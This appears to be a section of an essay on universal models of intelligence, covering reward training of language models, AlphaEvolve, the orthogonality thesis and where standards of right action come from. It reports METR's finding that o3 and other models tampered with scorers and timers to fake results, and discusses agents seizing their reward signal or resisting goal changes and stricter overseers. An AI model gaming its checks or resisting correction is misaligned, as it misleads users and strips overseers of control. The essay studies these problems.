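DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested how much a pretrained model could learn from rewards alone. In January 2025 it described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained this way without first showing worked solutions to the model. Simple rules set the reward, mainly by checking whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right or whether a program passed its tests. The model's success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Silver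 and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion that the right incentives can replace explicit teaching.

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns 1. The average is 0.25, so the right answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from this reward about how to solve the problem.

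A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts gets at least one right answer in about 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts. A model that solves it once in a million attempts needs about 62,500 such groups, on average, to get one. Pretraining therefore saves time, and without it the model might never produce an answer worth rewarding.

Before any reward training, DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text, including a great deal of mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that the base model already corrected itself sometimes, a habit people had attributed to the rewards. R1-Zero thus resembles the agent in Hutter's argument about examples, which gets its content from examples and learns to use it from a much smaller amount of reward, so it is poor evidence that reward alone would have been enough.

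### Does reward training add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reward training teaches a model anything new. They gave models many attempts at each problem, both before and after reward training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed many, often hundreds.

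An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen. The first two columns give the chance of success on one attempt.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After reward training | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

Reward training made the usual method more reliable but eliminated the rare method that solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions enabled models to produce new solutions.

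Their measure can count lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the competition that DeepSeek used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check for this and found valid reasoning behind many of the right answers. Xumeng Wen and others replied later in 2025 that a fair count should require both correct reasoning and a correct answer. By that standard, they found that reward training did extend what models could do.

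Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia objected that the reward training had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. A finite number of failures can't show that the starting model had no chance of success, but raising a tiny chance to near certainty gives a model a new ability in practice.

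Lifan Yuan and others reduced this uncertainty by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately, then rewarded it for applying two in succession. The model learned to combine more than two. Training on worked examples of the same combinations gave much poorer results. This suggests that reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has into new ones.

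These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and developers have since greatly increased the amount of reward training. I therefore think the finding of Yue and colleagues describes particular training runs, not a limit on learning from reward. The concern hardly applies to AIXI, because its mixture gives every computable environment some weight from the start, whereas a network trained on its own answers can only reinforce what it happens to try.

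### Selection over programs

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, goes beyond human examples without training the language model further. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It selects earlier programs from a store and shows them, with their scores, to a language model.
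2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into the store, where they can become parents of later ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

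AlphaEvolve works by selection, but its mutations are much better than nature's because its language model has learned from human code which changes are likely to make sense and is given the scores of earlier attempts. When the researchers removed the evolutionary process or used only a smaller language model, the results got worse.

AlphaEvolve supports Silver and Sutton's view that an external score can take a system beyond the examples it learned from. It also shows how much the search depends on those examples. The method works only where somebody can write an evaluator, and the quality of the programs it produces depends on how well that evaluator measures success.

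### When the model pursues the score

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that several recent models had manipulated the programs that scored them. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it and interfered with the clock that timed the program. METR found such cheating in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. In the first set, models could often see the scoring code, which probably explains much of the difference.

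Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the cheating. When METR described the behaviour to o3 and asked whether it matched what the user wanted, the answer was no in all ten trials.

People call this reward hacking, and it resembles the wireheading that theorists predicted for AIXI. But METR was testing a finished model, so a high score brought no reward or further training. AIXI would have no reason to raise a score that wasn't part of its reward. More likely, similar tricks had earned rewards during training and become a habit. The model may also have learned from human text how people game tests, and Ortega's agent could pick up the same habit by imitation.

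DeepSeek used simple rules to score R1-Zero because it expected the model to exploit a learned reward model. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could correct a faulty reward when they notice its bad effects, although they admit that this offers no guarantee. Users may have no reason to suspect a fault if, for example, a timer wrongly shows that a program has become faster.

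## Where the standard of right action comes from

Every universal model of intelligence depends on something to settle what counts as right action, just as a user needs some other idea of what counts as fast to notice that a timer is faulty.

| Model | Source of the standard | Form it takes | Who can change it | In a situation it does not cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | Whoever or whatever sends the reward | A number in each percept | The sender, or anyone who gains control of the signal, including the agent | The agent predicts the reward from past rewards |
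| Agent with a utility function | The designer | A rule that scores every history | Whoever can rewrite the agent's code | The rule gives a score anyway, whether or not the designer would agree |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | The designer | The weight of the hypotheses that observations rule out | Whoever can rewrite the agent's code | None arises, since the rule applies to any observation |
| Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), trained by people | Those who choose the recordings | Histories in which everything the agent did was right | The same people, by choosing new recordings | The agent follows short policies that fit the old recordings |
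| ACI in nature | The survival of the agent's ancestors | A compressed record of what they did | Selection, over generations | The organism continues the old pattern and lives or dies |
| The imitator of Cohen and colleagues | The demonstrator | Actions the demonstrator chose | The demonstrator | The agent asks, and has no defined action if nobody answers |
| Ortega's imitator | Whatever writes the world's part of the transcript | Answers in slots the agent could have filled | Whoever supplies the answers | The agent draws a program that fits the transcript |
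| Animal with an evolved reward | Selection among its ancestors | An inborn reward circuit | Selection over generations, or a drug within one lifetime | The animal pursues the reward even if it no longer aids survival |

None of these agents works out for itself what it ought to do.

### Rewards that somebody else assigns

When the reward comes from outside the agent, the same agent can serve any purpose. AIXI's equation is the same whether the rewards are for winning at chess or for cleaning a kitchen. People can also inspect the purpose by reading the program that calculates the reward or by checking the list of what a person has rewarded. A purpose given only as a thousand recordings is harder to check because people first have to infer it.

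AIXI illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can accompany almost any degree of intelligence. Bostrom introduced the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be brilliant in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

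Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. He argues that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward, and that AIXI pursues whatever reward it is given. He also calls AIXI the best possible reward maximiser, up to a constant. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample to that claim, but his argument needs only an agent that is very capable whichever reward it gets. For agents that could exist in our universe, he argues that a critic would have to believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could pursue, even if a highly motivated society spent a million years trying to build one.

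A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that many combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them. Bostrom answers that an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand moral truths fully. Such truths clearly wouldn't motivate AIXI. It could predict every moral judgment people make, but it would act on those judgments only as far as they affected its reward.

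Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same text as their knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without such values would have far too many possibilities to search. This doesn't affect AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, but a real machine needs some sense of what matters. A machine can have that sense and still not act on it, as o3's cheating in METR's tests showed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the more modest conclusion from the thesis that a very capable system won't necessarily have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

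AIXI can serve any purpose, so its definition doesn't help us decide what to reward. Armstrong's argument covers only measurable goals, and measuring a goal can take most of the effort. Heylighen gives the example of someone choosing a product who cares about safety, price, beauty, sustainability and much else. Even with a list of only 24 criteria, nobody could give each one an exact score or say how much it should count. The criteria may also interact, and 24 criteria form 276 pairs. A goal can also leave out something essential, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he needed to eat.

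Heylighen concludes that nobody can specify a complete utility function for the real world. A person who assigns rewards as events unfold doesn't need one, but still has to tell good results from bad ones before the bad ones cause harm.

### Choosing examples is also judging

ACI is meant to work without rewards, but somebody has to decide which histories are right. Pyinya's judgment function records each decision as a 1 or a 0. If AIXI received that one bit at the end of its life as its only reward, it would choose the policy most likely to end with a 1, which is also the policy that Pyinya's definition of value ranks highest.

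Examples can be converted into rewards without a judge. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) takes any deterministic policy and defines a reward of 1 for the action the policy would choose and 0 for every other action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the policy exactly. This saves no work, because the reward contains the whole policy. But it shows that we can't tell where a standard came from by whether it is written as a reward or as a pattern of behaviour.

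Two differences remain. ACI receives its judgments before it starts acting, so it has no live signal to take over, although somebody could still tamper with the recordings. The recordings also contain far more information than the judgments. Suppose an operator makes 200 recordings of a million bits each and keeps 150 of them. Her 200 yes-or-no decisions supply at most 200 bits, while the recordings she keeps may hold up to 150 million bits about how to do the job. Examples therefore greatly reduce how much a judge has to communicate, but ACI still needs a judge.

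### What behaviour leaves open about preferences

An agent cannot replace the judge by inferring what people want from their ordinary behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this inference fails even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy is p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Observing a person's behaviour therefore can't, on its own, rule out any reward function.

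Solomonoff's remedy for too many explanations, favouring the shortest, doesn't work here. Suppose the policy of the chess player who overlooked a threat and lost his queen takes 1,000 bits to describe. The lengths below are illustrative.

| What he wants | How he turns it into moves | Length of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To win | He plans well but overlooks some threats | 1,300 bits |
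| To lose | He plans in the same way, but for the opposite of what he wants | 1,310 bits |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | He does what he most wants at each step | 1,020 bits |
| To avoid exactly the moves he makes | He does what he least wants at each step | 1,030 bits |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever he wants | 1,010 bits |

All five explanations predict the same moves. In each one, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The last three come close to that limit because they consist of the policy and a few simple instructions. The first is longer because it also specifies which moves were mistakes. With these numbers, "he wants nothing" gets 2²⁹⁰ times the weight of "he wants to win".

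Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, on any reference machine that can express a few basic operations briefly, the last three kinds of explanation are among the shortest, and reversing the goal changes the length by only a small constant. The reversal worries me less than the short explanations, since ten extra bits leave the reversed goal with about a thousandth of the weight. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a buyer's preferences would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

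Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which no amount of observation can supply. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes.

An agent that only continues behaviour needs the policy and not the reasons behind it, so it avoids the problem wherever the policy is known. But real recordings cover only some situations. Suppose the chess club starts playing a variant in which the first player to lose all his pieces wins. A player who wants to win should give his queen away, while one who moves by habit would protect it. Both explanations of the players' moves fit every recorded game, so ACI has to choose between them by length, and the shorter one may be wrong.

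The problem also returns when people want the agent to outperform its demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann give this goal as one reason for inferring a reward function.

### What selection history can settle

Natural selection produced hearts and eyes without anyone judging them, and many philosophers think it also determined what these organs are supposed to do. On the etiological theory of function, a part's function is the effect that led selection to favour parts of that kind. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive and reproduce, so only pumping is its function.

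Karen Neander gave a definition along these lines in 1991. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that definitions without history deal badly with parts that can't do their job. A heart too damaged to pump is still supposed to pump, because of what earlier hearts did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), philosophers usually want such a theory to distinguish function from malfunction and to exclude lucky uses, such as a nose holding up a pair of glasses.

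Pyinya counts everything the ancestors did as right, including thumping, whereas the etiological theory counts only the effects that explain why a trait spread or persisted.

The best-known objection to the etiological theory is Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson formed by particles colliding by chance. The copy has no ancestors, so on this theory its heart has no function. On the theories of mind that build on this idea, its thoughts aren't about anything either, though Davidson's friends would notice no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two kinds of reply. Fred Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, with a fuel gauge that doesn't move. Nothing designed the gauge to move, so it isn't broken, though we'd be tempted to say it is. Others compare function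 to water. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition isn't water, even if people would call it that.

These replies make the theory easier to accept as an account of function, but it still has an awkward consequence for universal models. Two agents with the same code and behaviour could have different standards of right action because their histories differ, and nobody could tell which standard applied by examining them. Rival "organisational" theories avoid this by defining a part's function by how it helps to keep its organism going now. Under these theories, Swampman's heart would have a function as soon as it started to sustain him.

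A second difficulty is that selection may not settle what an animal is trying to do. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and where frogs evolved, such things were usually food. Snapping at a plastic pellet is a mistake if the frog's goal is food, but not if its goal is small, dark, moving things. Selection can separate two effects when only one of them helped, as with the heart's pumping and thumping. Here both mattered, because the frog got its food by responding to the moving spot.

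On Neander's theory, the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, because it never responded to nutritional value as such. Theories based on what benefited the frog suggest that it represents food instead. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga finds the existing solutions inadequate and proposes another, while Bergman suggests accepting that some representations have no single exact meaning. The kitchen robot's case is ambiguous in the same way, because a clean floor and a 1 on the wire had always occurred together. Selection history therefore helps least in situations that separate things which used to coincide, and those are the situations where a standard is most needed.

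Even the function can depend on circumstances. Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that many traits help or harm depending on how common they are, as with the moths whose colour protects them only while it is rare. Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if populations usually settle into a stable balance. The moths do settle into one, with equal numbers of grey and brown, but neither colour then has an advantage for selection to act on.

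### Working properly and acting well

Even if philosophers settled all these disputes and we knew the function of every trait, we couldn't conclude that whatever an organism's ancestors did was right.

If Pyinya's record of the ancestors is the standard, useless and even harmful traits would count as right, because survivors carry those too. Emus still have small wings, though they can't fly. The sickle-cell gene spread because one copy protects against malaria, but a child who inherits two copies becomes seriously ill.

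Selection also acts on whole lives and lineages, so it can't show whether a single act was right. Suppose each generation of a lineage takes one pointless risk with a 1 per cent chance of death. About 82 per cent of such lineages would last twenty generations, since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. Each surviving lineage would have a record of twenty successes, although taking the risk was a mistake every time. Similarly, a bird may make a million choices and raise three chicks, and we can't tell from the number of chicks which choices helped.

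A logical gap remains between what a trait is for and what anyone ought to do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume warned against deriving statements about what ought to be from statements about what is. Suppose selection favoured revenge because it deterred attackers. Revenge would then have a function, and a person who never felt vengeful might be malfunctioning, but it wouldn't follow that anyone should take revenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the etiological theory treat functional norms as descriptive and agree that no "ought" follows from them without further premises.

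Pyinya could consistently reply that natural ACI describes what counts as success for an organism and makes no moral claim, but such a theory wouldn't tell people which examples to give a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the shortcut of treating evolution's goals as ours, saying the two are "certainly not" roughly the same. People who use contraception, for example, deliberately seek the evolved reward of sex while avoiding reproduction.

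### Who judges the judge?

If a hospital trains a robot nurse using rewards from a doctor, a second doctor could check the first one's judgments. But then somebody has to choose the second doctor and decide what makes a check good, and the same problem arises with each further level of checking.

With AIXI, the final judge of right action is whoever controls the reward signal. The definition specifies only that AIXI maximises the reward it receives, and includes no reason why that person's judgment should be final. If the agent seizes the signal, it becomes the final judge of its own actions and approves of all of them.

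ACI treats its precedents as right by definition. For Cohen and colleagues, the standard is what the demonstrator does, and for Ortega, it is what the world would have written. The agent has no way to judge whether the doctor in the recordings treated the patient well. Whoever chose the recordings had to make that judgment, perhaps without noticing, since including an ordinary day's work also means approving it.

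Selection, which Pyinya offered as ACI's caretaker, ends the regress without a judge, because some lineages survived and others didn't, whatever anyone thinks of them. But survival only shows which behaviour lasted. Concluding that this behaviour was right requires the further premise that what lasts is right, and a critic can ask why anyone should accept that premise.

Every practical system of judgment has a final authority that can make mistakes, as a country's highest court does, so it matters whether somebody can correct them later. Bostrom points out that an agent with a final goal usually has a reason to stop others from changing that goal, since the changed agent would no longer work towards the original one. This applies directly to an agent with a built-in utility function. AIXI has a similar reason to resist a stricter doctor who would give it less reward. An agent that learns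 from examples may accept correction if its examples show people accepting it, but only if the pattern carries over to an agent that could refuse. Selection can remove a harmful trait if its carriers leave fewer descendants, but it doesn't remove cruelty that has no such effect.
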